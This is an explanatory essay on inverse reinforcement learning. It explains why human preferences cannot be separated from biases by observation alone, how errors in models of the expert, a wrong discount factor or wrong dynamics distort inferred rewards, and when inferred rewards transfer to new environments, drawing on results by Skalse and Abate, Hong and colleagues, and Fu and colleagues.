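People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, an essay on ways around the result, suggests that people may be born with these assumptions. A commenter on the essay proposes that people use their own minds to simulate others, and offers as evidence that people find it much harder to infer the goals of someone whose brain works unusually.

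If this is right, it explains why people agree but doesn't show that they are correct. Two observers with similar minds could make the same mistake about a third person. The explanation also implies that a program without a human mind wouldn't make these judgements naturally, so someone would have to supply the assumptions. *Learning human preferences* says that a few assumptions might be enough, but that people's beliefs, preferences and biases might also be too entangled to separate even with many examples. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests another assumption, that what people say they want should mostly agree with what they do. This assumption would need a further rule for conflicts, such as a smoker who says he wants to quit.

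### Christiano's argument

In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the formal proof. He imagines an analyst with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks that finding even a reasonable approximation to what the person wants would still be a wide-open problem.

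A machine that followed the table would copy the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, it has to correct the mistakes and keep everything else. All of the improvement therefore depends on the model of mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Models are usually improved by making their predictions more accurate, but that doesn't help to choose a model of mistakes, because two models can predict the student's late paper equally well and disagree about whether the lateness was a mistake.

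Christiano accepts that a simple model of mistakes can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving, where people act almost rationally. He doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also expects that fully describing how people depart from rationality would be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour.

### Whether there is a true reward to find

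Christiano thinks cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he suspects it is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to learn about a person's wishes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists many other critics of the idea that a utility function can represent human preferences, and argues that most AI alignment research does not yet account for their objections.

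A person may have several aims and no fixed way of trading them off. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job near her ageing parents and a better-paid one abroad. The first is better for her family and the second for her career, and she doesn't regard either as better overall. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a forced choice of this kind with a random weight on each aim. An observer who assumes that she has a single utility function will conclude that her rationality is limited, even though she is rational and has no overall ranking. A method that must return one reward function would have to include a fixed trade-off between family and career that she doesn't have.

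People can also be unsure of their own values. Suppose two people both give animal suffering 0.6 times the weight of human suffering. One is certain of this figure. The other thinks there is a 60% chance that the two matter equally and a 40% chance that animal suffering doesn't matter at all. They will make the same choices as long as neither learns anything new, but a good argument could change the second person's mind completely. A helper might therefore do more for that person by finding the argument than by acting on the 0.6. An observer could tell the two people apart if the second looked for such arguments, but not if none were available.

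### Learning the bias with help from an assumption

Shah and colleagues tested two methods that avoid the impossibility result by making extra assumptions. Both train a neural network to act as the planner and assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. One also assumes that the analyst knows what the person wanted in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in others. The other assumes that the person is close to rational. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

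The tests used twelve simulated experts on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. The experts included short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolically discounting ones, each with and without softmax noise. The first results column below shows the true reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve experts. The second covers only the optimal expert and shows how often each method predicted its actions after the walls had moved.

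| Method | Reward earned, % of the maximum | Actions predicted, % |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal expert | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| Assume a softmax expert | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 62.0 |
| Learn both, starting from a rational planner | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| Learn both, without that start | 2.6 | 72.4 |

The method with no assumption about rationality predicted actions best but inferred rewards worst, so predictive accuracy would be a poor basis for choosing between these methods. It earned the same 2.6% for every expert, which suggests that everything the network learned went into the planner rather than the reward, as in the indifferent explanation.

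Learning the planner made results worse because the network planned only approximately. For an optimal expert, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the method with known rewards. Although the exact planner assumed an optimal expert, it did better than both learning methods for every expert without noise, including the biased ones. But it earned just 8.7% for an expert whose only fault was softmax noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that, until learned planners improve, programs will need to combine learning with what is already known about human biases.

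Starting from a rational planner works only if people mostly get what they want. It would probably mislead an analyst about a long-term smoker who wants to quit. Using known rewards requires someone to specify what people want in some tasks, and it requires people to have the same biases in the other tasks. Shah and colleagues call the second requirement a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Using known rewards is easier to defend in sport. Rawat and Rust give the example of a server who wants to win the game. An economist can set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, then use the server's choices to infer what the server believes about the chances of winning.

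Another approach is to list the possible biases in advance and estimate their strength. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for AI agents, estimating their preferences together with their discounting, limits on planning, inconsistency, tendency to repeat actions and occasional lapses. This approach assumes that the list is complete. If a bias is missing from it, the method may mistake that bias for a preference.

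*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines a much weaker assumption, that the expert is still learning and that their average shortfall disappears over time. In general, this assumption is enough to identify only the expert's preferred action in each state. Adding an assumption such as softmax choice lets us bound the error in the inferred rewards, and the bound depends on how often the expert visits each state.

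### Testing for a bias by intervening

An observer can also change what happens to a person and watch how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success, such as slot machines. The person learns from experience but may misperceive the results, and the observer sees only the choices.

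Suppose the person mistakes half of all failures for successes. A machine that pays out 40% of the time then seems to pay out 70%, because the person counts half of the 60% of failures as wins. Someone without this bias would behave exactly the same way if the machine did pay out 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that watching the choices can never distinguish the two people. In their simulations, even the best possible rule for telling them apart was right only half the time, the same as guessing.

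Confirmation bias is easier to expose. In one model, a person who is confident that a machine is good becomes more likely to see its failures as successes, and can get stuck on a poor machine. In one simulation, a biased person had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one after 1,000 choices. The observer can test for the bias by making the chosen machine fail repeatedly. An unbiased person soon gives up on it, while a biased one keeps playing.

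When the observer also forced the person to keep choosing the same machine, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types of people clearly. When people could choose freely, the test took 27 rounds, but an unbiased person faced about 10 forced failures instead of 16. The test can't detect the bias of someone who overlooks some successes but always recognises a failure, because that person responds to forced failures just as an unbiased person would.

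Biechy and colleagues ran these tests on simulated people. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that real tests should never fabricate outcomes.

These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because a person's full policy already includes how they would respond to forced failures. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that people want only to win and that they learn in one of two known ways. Someone who kept playing a losing machine because they liked its music would appear to have confirmation bias.

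## How much an error in the model of the expert changes the inferred reward

No behaviour model describes a real person exactly, and adding another bias to the model will still leave some out. An inferred reward can still be useful if a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. This holds in some cases, but in others an error too small to notice in the data reverses the inferred preference.

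### Choices that are almost certain

Suppose a softmax expert with β = 1 takes one of two actions 99% of the time. The log-odds are log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, so an analyst concludes that this action is worth 4.6 more than the other. If the expert takes it 99.9% of the time, the inferred difference is 6.9. An increase of 0.9 percentage points in how often the expert takes the action raises the inferred difference by 50%. The same increase from the 71% in the two-room example would raise it by only about 5%, from 0.90 to 0.94.

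An expert who takes the usual action 99.9% of the time takes the other action a tenth as often as one who takes the usual action 99% of the time. The softmax formula turns ratios of probabilities into differences in value, so the inferred difference in value between the actions is larger for the first expert. Telling the two experts apart takes a long record. Over 100 choices, the 99% expert has a 37% chance of taking the usual action every time, and the 99.9% expert has a 90% chance.

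People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with value. The softmax expert who loses 100 by leaving room B almost never leaves. But if the expert is distracted on 1% of steps and picks an action at random, they leave B on 0.5% of steps. An analyst who assumes pure softmax choice then infers that the values of staying and leaving differ by log(0.995/0.005) = 5.3 instead of 101.9.

The best plan is still to go to B and stay there, so a robot that can follow it exactly loses no reward. But suppose the robot leaves B by accident one step in ten. Going to B is then worth about −75 under the true reward, so the robot should stay in A, which is worth 0. Under the inferred reward, going to B still has the higher value.

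The assumed shape of the noise matters too. Under the softmax formula, choosing an option 99.9% of the time implies a preference 7.7 times as strong as choosing it 71% of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve instead, the ratio is 5.6. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn which of several options pays best. Assuming the wrong noise distribution caused an error, and the choice of distribution also affected how much other errors in the model grew. A wrong assumption about the learner's initial uncertainty mattered less in the long run. In a test with four options and 2,000 rounds, it caused the largest errors early on, and they generally shrank as the learner gained experience.

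Ordinary margins of error don't account for mistakes in the model of the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* derives bounds on the error that comes from limited data, but those bounds assume that the person chooses according to the softmax model. If the person chooses in some other way, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

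### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors in a behaviour model are harmless. In their set-up, the expert follows one model, but the analyst assumes another and finds a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly under the assumed model. The error is harmless if every reward the analyst could find this way is equivalent to the true one, which can mean that both rank all policies in the same order or only that both have the same best policies.

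Suppose the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, and an expert in the two rooms has β = 2. An analyst who assumes β = 1 infers rewards of 0 for A and 2 for B, twice the true values. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the mistake is harmless. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error in the softmax model that is harmless by this standard.

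The true β can vary between people, but each person's β must be the same in every state. Suppose the expert is more careful in B, with β = 3 there and β = 1 in A. An analyst who assumes β = 1 throughout infers that the better action is worth 0.9 more in A and 2.7 more in B. With A as the starting state, the true value of moving at every step is 4.74 and the true value of never moving is 0. Under the inferred reward, moving at every step falls 12.8 short of the best plan and never moving falls 9 short, so their order is reversed.

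If only the best policy has to be right, the softmax model tolerates far more error. It works for any expert whose most likely action in every state is the best one, provided that the expert sometimes takes the others. This includes the expert who is more careful in B, and someone who picks the better of two actions 51% of the time whatever is at stake. It excludes someone who really wants a reward of 10 three steps later more than a reward of 6 now, but usually takes the 6.

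Even confusing the two standard models of a noisy expert can produce an inferred reward with the wrong best policy. A maximum-causal-entropy expert gets a bonus for unpredictability, so it values having many options. Suppose one corridor leads to a single door worth 1, and another leads to a hall with ten doors worth nothing. With α = 1 and no discounting, this expert values the hall at log 10 = 2.3 and chooses it 79% of the time. An analyst who assumes ordinary softmax choice would infer that the doors in the hall lead to something worth 1.3 more than the single door.

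An analyst who assumes the expert is optimal treats every action the expert takes as a best action. If the expert leaves B once by accident, the analyst infers that the expert finds leaving as good as staying.

| Assumed expert | Harmless errors if the full ranking must be right | Harmless errors if only the best policy must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | a wrong β | any, if the likeliest action is always the best one |
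| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong α | some, but with no simple description |
| Optimal | none | none |

Skalse and Abate also prove that if the expert's actions don't give an analyst with the right model enough information about the reward, they won't give enough to an analyst with a wrong model either.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

None of these models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics by either standard, however small the error. In the two rooms, suppose the expert discounts by γ = 0.9 but the analyst assumes 0.91. The following reward then fits the softmax behaviour perfectly:

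| | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A reward that fits if γ = 0.91 | −0.9 | −91 | 9 | 99.1 |

With γ = 0.91, entering B gives a reward of −91, and the discounted rewards for staying there afterwards add up to exactly 91. Staying in A gives −0.9 at every step, so the best plan is to go to B and stay, as the expert usually does. With the correct γ of 0.9, the discounted rewards for staying in B add up to only 81. The best plan is then to stay in A, and to leave B if the agent starts there, which is the opposite of what the expert wants.

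Potential shaping is harmless only because the amounts it adds cancel from one step to the next, which requires γ to be exactly right. If γ is wrong, each step leaves a remainder equal to the error in γ times the potential of the next state. Here the remainder is 0.01 × 100 = 1 for each step that ends in B, as much as the true reward for being there. Behaviour does not limit the size of the potentials, so the remainder can be arbitrarily large.

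An error in the assumed chance of each outcome can have a similar effect. Suppose Zurcher's engines fail in 11% of months, but an analyst assumes 10% and infers an average loss of 100 a month. The behaviour determines this average but not the difference in loss between a month with a failure and a month without one. If the analyst infers a difference of 100,000, using the true failure rate raises the average loss from 100 to 1,100.

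An analyst who plans with the same wrong γ they used for the inference may not notice the error for a long time, because the two mistakes cancel and the plan follows the expert's most likely actions. The error causes problems when someone corrects γ or treats the inferred rewards as a description of what the expert wants.

Even a slightly wrong γ can give a reward that is not close to the true one. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. They prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however small the error in γ, and the same holds for errors in the dynamics. The result for γ surprised them because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which γ an expert was using.

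A more realistic account of human error is unlikely to help. The proofs apply to any behaviour model in which shaping or redistributing the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, and this includes most models that build on Q-values. Knowing roughly what people want doesn't help by itself either, because every true reward has a badly wrong counterpart that the data can't rule out. The analyst would also need a reason to exclude that counterpart in advance.

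### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate then consider any error that keeps the expert's action probabilities close to the model's predictions, including the error from estimating those probabilities from a limited number of observations. A behaviour model is safe against such errors exactly when very different rewards always produce clearly different behaviour.

No continuous model has this property, because all very small rewards lead to nearly random choice. If each step in B is worth 0.01 more than a step in A, a softmax expert with β = 1 moves out of A 50.2% of the time. If each step in B is worth 0.01 less, the expert moves out 49.8% of the time, so a change of less than half a percentage point in this rate reverses the inferred preference.

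Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which describe people who hardly care. Their scale also leaves out the size of rewards, so a mistake about a nearly indifferent person counts as much as one about a person with strong wishes. But the problem extends to people who care a good deal and choose carelessly. An expert with the ordinary reward of 1 for B and a β of 0.01 would also move 50.2% of the time.

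### A bias designed to mislead

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives a more hopeful account, though it also starts with a negative result. In its setting, the reward depends on a few unknown numbers, called parameters. The analyst picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model.

In their example, the expert makes a single choice of a number between 0 and 1. The unknown parameter θ also lies between 0 and 1. Low numbers are better when θ is near 0, and high numbers are better when it is near 1. The analyst sees the expert choose 1, assumes softmax choice, and infers that θ is about 1. But θ is actually close to 0, and people with such a low θ greatly overrate the numbers in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, the model predicts their overall behaviour almost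 exactly.

Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small departure from the assumed model of the expert can make the inferred parameters wrong by half their possible range. Such a departure exists for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, and each recorded action can still be the expert's most likely one.

Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice. It requires an expert who is biased towards exactly the actions in the data and unlikely to take nearly identical ones. A driver might habitually brake too late, but wouldn't favour one exact pedal pressure and avoid every pressure close to it. Still, the result rules out a guarantee about the inferred reward based only on how closely the model matches the expert's behaviour.

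### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong and colleagues get a guarantee by adding a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. So an action that becomes less likely as θ rises can't become more likely again as θ rises further. If θ is how much someone likes chocolate, raising it should never make them switch from chocolate to vanilla.

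Under this condition,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The average is over the data sets the expert might produce. The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and its probability under the assumed model. It is calculated only at the true reward and over the states the expert visits. If the expert takes an action 99% of the time and the model predicts 99.9%, the divergence is 0.014. Halving the divergence halves the largest possible squared error.

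The bound depends on c, which can be very small. For a softmax choice between two options with β = 1, where θ is the difference in value, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either option. This is 0.21 at 71% but only 0.001 at 99.9%. The bound has to use the smallest curvature that any possible θ could produce. If some possible θ would make the expert choose one option 99.9% of the time, the bound multiplies the model error by about 2,000, because of the same sensitivity that near-certain choices showed earlier.

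The condition can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Taken literally, the condition also fails if θ makes no difference to what the expert does in even one state. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds.

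For an expert with a wrong idea of the dynamics or an unexpected discount factor, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error. For the discount factor, the limit is

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)],

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* the real one. In the two rooms, with 0.91 in place of 0.9, the formula allows a divergence of 4.4, while the actual divergence is about 0.00001. The formula is useful for showing that the error shrinks steadily as the assumed γ improves, but it says little about how large the error is.

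### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases have the same effect as the designed one. In three 8-by-4 grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer square worth 1, while avoiding lava. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The analyst knew everything except the distant goal's value, which could be anything from 1 to 4, and assumed the person was noisily optimal with γ = 0.98.

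Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray, so they set out for the goal when the nearer square was the safer choice. Others were short-sighted and settled too readily for the nearer square. The error in the inferred value grew with either bias, but less than proportionally to the divergence, and small divergences never produced large errors.

The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, and each data set held 10,000 observations. The same pattern appeared when the simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or hadn't finished learning the game.

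Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They started with a model of a nearly optimal player and mixed in more and more of the human policy. The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the model came closer to the human policy.

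These results make it less likely that everyday biases resemble the designed bias. They are weaker evidence about human values, because each test had a single unknown number and the analyst already knew what kind of thing the player wanted. Mixing in the true policy also improves a model evenly, which no researcher could do without already having that policy. A real improvement might correct for impatience but not for a false belief.

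### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. If an analyst assumes β = 1 for an expert with β = 2, the inferred rewards are twice their true size. Hong and colleagues count this as an error because they measure the distance between the inferred and true parameters, while Skalse and Abate do not, because the ranking of policies is unchanged. The reverse holds for the nearly indifferent expert, since 0.01 and −0.01 are numerically close but rank the policies in opposite orders.

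The more important difference is which rewards the analyst considers. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits best when the model is correct, which sets aside the ambiguity that remains even under a correct model. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and their results on discounting and dynamics come from that ambiguity.

Suppose two analysts observe the same behaviour in the two-room example, and both mistakenly use γ = 0.91 instead of 0.9. One who allows any reward may infer a reward that would send people back to A. The other assumes that people care only about which room they are in, sets the reward for A to 0, and infers a reward of 0.99 for B instead of 1.

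An analyst can check how stable such an answer is by repeating the inference with other discount factors. Values of γ from 0.85 to 0.95 give a reward for B between 1.06 and 0.95. But an expert who gets 9 for entering B, −9 for leaving it and nothing for being there would produce exactly the same figures. The check therefore shows that the answer depends little on γ, but not that the analyst was right to consider only rewards for being in a room.

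Villin and colleagues later measured the error by the value lost when acting on the inferred reward. They report that their guarantees on this loss still hold if the assumption about the expert's noise is wrong, but with an additional loss proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour. Like Hong and colleagues, they require the analyst to know the dynamics and the right features.

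How far to trust an inferred reward therefore depends on its use. To find the best action in the environment where the expert was observed, an analyst who assumes softmax choice needs the expert's most likely action to be the best one in every state, and must keep the same assumptions throughout. To say how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, the analyst needs much more: the right assumptions about noise and the discount factor, and a reason from outside the data for the form of the reward. Skalse and Abate think no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, and recommend testing inferred rewards carefully and combining them with other kinds of evidence.

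*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which calls reward inference "highly brittle to model misspecification", proposes dropping the explicit behaviour model. Instead, a program learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour by training on tasks whose rewards are known. Like the planner that Shah and colleagues trained on such tasks, it is reliable only if people choose in new tasks much as they did in the training tasks.

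## Using an inferred reward in a new environment

Transfer means inferring a reward in one environment and using it to plan in another. It can fail even when the behaviour model is exactly right and the data are unlimited, because rewards that make the same actions best in the old environment can make opposite actions best in the new one.

### The two rooms after the swap

In the two-room example, potential shaping with a potential of 10 for room B changed the true rewards to 0 for staying in A, 9 for moving from A to B, 0 for staying in B and −9 for leaving B. An agent that plans with these rewards in the original rooms goes to B and stays there, as it should.

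Now suppose the new environment swaps the effects of "stay" and "move" in A. Pressing "move" in A still earns 9 under the inferred reward, but the agent now remains in A and can repeat it, for an inferred total of 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90. Pressing "stay" earns 0 and takes the agent to B. The best plan from there is to return to A for a reward of −9, so pressing "stay" is worth 0.9 × (−9 + 81) = 64.8. The agent therefore presses "move" forever and gets a true return of 0, when it could have had 9.

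A copy of the expert's old policy also presses "move" in A and gets nothing. But when both start in B, copying the policy works better than using the inferred reward. The copy stays there and collects the full 10, while the agent with the inferred reward leaves after one step and gets 1.

### The same rooms with a different discount factor

Changing the discount factor γ can cause the same problem, for example when an economist wants to know what a firm would do at a higher interest rate. Attaching −10 to B instead of 10 gives rewards of 0, −9, 2 and 11, which fit the expert perfectly at γ = 0.9.

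| | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Inferred reward | 0 | −9 | 2 | 11 |
| Inferred value of the action at γ = 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 | 20 | 19.1 |
| Inferred value of the action at γ = 0.5 | 0 | −3.5 | 7.5 | 11 |

At γ = 0.5, an agent that maximizes the inferred reward stays in A and leaves B, although the best plan under the true reward is still to go to B and stay there.

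The shaping no longer cancels out, and leaves a remainder of (0.9 − 0.5) × (−10) = −4 for every step that ends in B. The expert's true reward for each such step is only 0.5, so the total is −3.5, and at this discount factor the inferred reward implies that the expert dislikes B.

If B has a reward of −10, the advice stays correct until γ falls below about 0.82, but if the reward is −1,000, the advice is already wrong at γ = 0.899.

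### The transfer theorems

Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are possible for any behaviour model in which potential shaping and redistribution of reward over next states leave behaviour unchanged. These models include the optimal, softmax and maximum-causal-entropy experts.

| What changes | Rewards that fit can disagree about the best policy | The disagreement can be as large as possible |
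|---|---|---|
| The dynamics, in at least one state | Theorem 52 | Theorem 53 |
| The discount factor, if actions affect what happens next | Theorem 54 | Theorem 55 |

On their scale for the distance between rewards, where 1 means opposite rankings, the set of rewards that fit the expert's behavior has a diameter of 1 in the new environment, whatever that behavior is. This also explains their earlier figure of 0.5 for an analyst with a slightly wrong γ, because if two candidates are 1 apart, any single answer is at least 0.5 from one of them.

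Skalse and Abate illustrate Theorem 53 with a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that tries to go right lands on the square directly to its right or on one of the two diagonal squares on that side, each with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. A "plain" reward could give 1 for landing on any of the three squares on the right and −1 for any of the three on the left. A "diagonal" reward could give −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both rewards, trying to go right earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so nobody could tell them apart by watching an expert on this grid. If the grid stops being slippery and every move goes where the agent aims it, an agent maximizing the plain reward goes right, while one maximizing the diagonal reward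 goes left.

The theorems hold even for a tiny change in the dynamics. In the original two rooms, "move" never fails, so the reward for pressing "move" in A and still being in A afterwards can be any number. If that reward is −1,000,000, it has no effect until "move" starts to fail once in a thousand tries. The penalty then averages 1,000 per press, so the agent stays in A forever. An even smaller change in the dynamics would have the same effect with a larger penalty.

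One possible solution is to consider fewer candidate rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that two rewards can't differ by shaping if each gives reward for only a single transition. If the true reward is probably sparse and the method looks for a sparse one, the theorems may no longer apply. This doesn't help much in the two rooms, because the true reward and the misleading 0, 9, 0, −9 both have two non-zero entries, and no reward that fits has fewer.

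### Rewards for arriving and rewards for pressing a button

The agent in the swapped rooms went wrong because its reward attached the 9 to an action. If the reward had instead been 9 for entering B and −9 for leaving it, regardless of the action taken, the agent would still have gone to B, because this kind of shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under any dynamics.

Skalse and Abate's Proposition 86 concerns rewards that agree about every possible gamble over sequences of states and actions, including gambles that no real environment offers. With the same discount factor, two rewards agree in this way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, written in terms of next states, and multiplication by a positive number.

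Averaging over next states removes this protection. In the original rooms, pressing "move" in A always leads to B, so "9 for going from A to B" and "9 for pressing 'move' in A" are equivalent; they differ only when the button does something else. A method whose rewards depend only on states and actions has to store the second, while one whose rewards can also depend on next states could store either, since the data fit both equally well.

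### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed avoiding the problem by learning a reward that cannot mention actions. Their method trains two programs against each other. One program, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner tries to make its steps look like the expert's. The discriminator judges the probability that a step is the expert's to be

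exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where π is the learner's policy and f is a function that the discriminator learns. If f can be any function of the state and action, training ends with f = log π(a | s) for the expert's policy. That is the log-probability reward again, which only repeats what the expert does. Fu and colleagues therefore require f to have the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

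The function h absorbs the shaping, and g is the reward to keep. In the two rooms, with a maximum-causal-entropy expert and α = 1, g is 0 for A and 1 for B, while h is 12.41 for A and 13.41 for B. For moving out of A, this gives 0 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 = −0.34, the logarithm of 71%. Discarding h and using only g in the swapped rooms produces the right plan.

Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy leads to the right policy under all dynamics, if two conditions hold. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and the original environment must link its states in a sufficiently varied way. A knight on a chessboard fails the second condition because it always alternates between light and dark squares. A bonus for dark squares would add the same total to every plan from a given starting square, so an observer could never detect it, but it would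 matter to a piece that could stand still. Adding a chance of staying put in every state is enough to meet the condition if every state can be reached from every other.

They also state the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to be right under all dynamics. This holds for rewards on states and actions, but not for rewards that depend on the next state, since a reward of 9 for entering B and −9 for leaving it also works under all dynamics.

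In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the method recovered the true reward, which was 1 in a single state. In simulated control tasks, its state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after large changes in the dynamics, while methods that ignored shaping failed. On tasks without such a change, it did about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses similar adversarial training only to copy the expert. By the end of training, GAIL's discriminator cannot distinguish the expert from the copy and scores every step 0.5, so it provides no reward to transfer.

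Later results fit this account. Villin and colleagues used what GAIL had learned from one environment as a reward in 1,000 new ones. The worst loss (multiplied by 100, as before) was 26.62 after training on the evenly different sets and 96.06 after training on the mixed ones, both larger than the losses of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning from a single environment.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the same condition, that the true reward must depend only on the state. People often care about actions too. Suppose the expert in the two rooms also dislikes moving, so each move lowers the reward by 0.5. The better action is then worth 0.85 more than the other in A and 1.85 more in B. Any reward that depends only on the room makes these two gaps equal, so in this case an analyst could notice that the condition fails.

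### Watching experts in sufficiently different environments

An analyst who doesn't want to rule out preferences about actions can watch the expert in a second environment. The rank test of Rolland and colleagues determines whether unlimited data from both environments would identify the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that passing this test guarantees little when the data are limited.

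In their example, a good state is worth 1 and a bad one is worth 0. In one environment, the expert lands in the bad state 75% of the time, whatever they do. In the other, they land there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state makes this slightly more likely. If that action adds one percentage point, the two environments pass the rank test. But an expert with γ = 0.9 and α = 1 who wants the good state avoids the action only 50.2% of the time, and one who wants the bad state avoids it 49.8% of the time. Telling them apart with 95% reliability would take more than 100,000 observations of that choice, so a learner could easily infer the reward with its sign reversed. In a third environment, where an agent can stay in the good state, an agent with the reversed reward leaves at every opportunity. Starting from the good state, it earns 5.26 instead of 10.

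Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment hides certain changes to the reward, namely those that amount to shaping there. Adding a constant is hidden everywhere, so they set it aside and measure the smallest angle θ between the remaining hidden directions of the two environments. For the two rooms and their swapped version, θ is about 56°. If the actions in A trade effects on only one step in a hundred, it is about 0.5°. They prove that

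loss in any new environment ≤ ε / [ησ sin²(θ/2)],

where ε is how far the observed experts fall short of the best policy under the inferred reward, and η and σ depend on the form of the expert's noise and the range of possible rewards. Going from 56° to 0.5° makes the bound more than 10,000 times looser.

The bound is a guide to what to aim for when choosing environments, but not to how much data to collect. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert with α = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, one factor in it is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that the bound describes the worst case.

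One experiment tested how well a reward inferred from two experts on a windy grid transferred to new environments. The wind blew in a different direction for each expert but was equally strong for both, pushing them one square further on anywhere from 1% to 100% of steps. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and brought the inferred reward closer to the true one. With stronger wind, the reward also transferred better to a grid with wind from a new direction and to a windless grid where the actions' effects were rearranged.

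Their result for a single expert qualifies Theorems 52 and 53. With only one environment, exact transfer to all nearby dynamics is impossible unless the learner restricts the kinds of reward it considers, but approximate transfer is possible if the rewards are bounded. The bound on the loss grows with D² sin²θ, where D is the largest distance between any two rewards the learner considers and θ is now the largest angle between the old environment and the new one. A cap on D excludes hidden reward values like −1,000,000, so a small change in the dynamics can cause only a limited loss. Skalse and Abate set no cap on D, and their scale leaves out the size of the rewards.

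Varied demonstrations help a policy learned by imitation less than they help an inferred reward. Villin and colleagues also tested a method that trains one policy to imitate experts from several environments. Its worst losses in the 1,000 new environments were 4.91 and 24.47, or 1.7 and 1.9 times the losses for rewards inferred from actively chosen environments.

### Predictions that hold for every reward that fits

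An analyst doesn't need to identify the reward if all the remaining candidates lead to the same policy. Rolland and colleagues show that the rewards inferred from two environments all lead to the right policy in a third if and only if watching the expert in the third would rule out none of them. The analyst can check this condition from the dynamics and discount factors alone, by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

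In a model of a firm's investment, the firm's behaviour in two environments did not determine its reward. Random changes in productivity had a spread of 0.02 in one environment and 0.04 in the other. The condition for transfer still held for a third environment with a spread of 0.6, so the analyst could predict the firm's behaviour there without knowing its reward.

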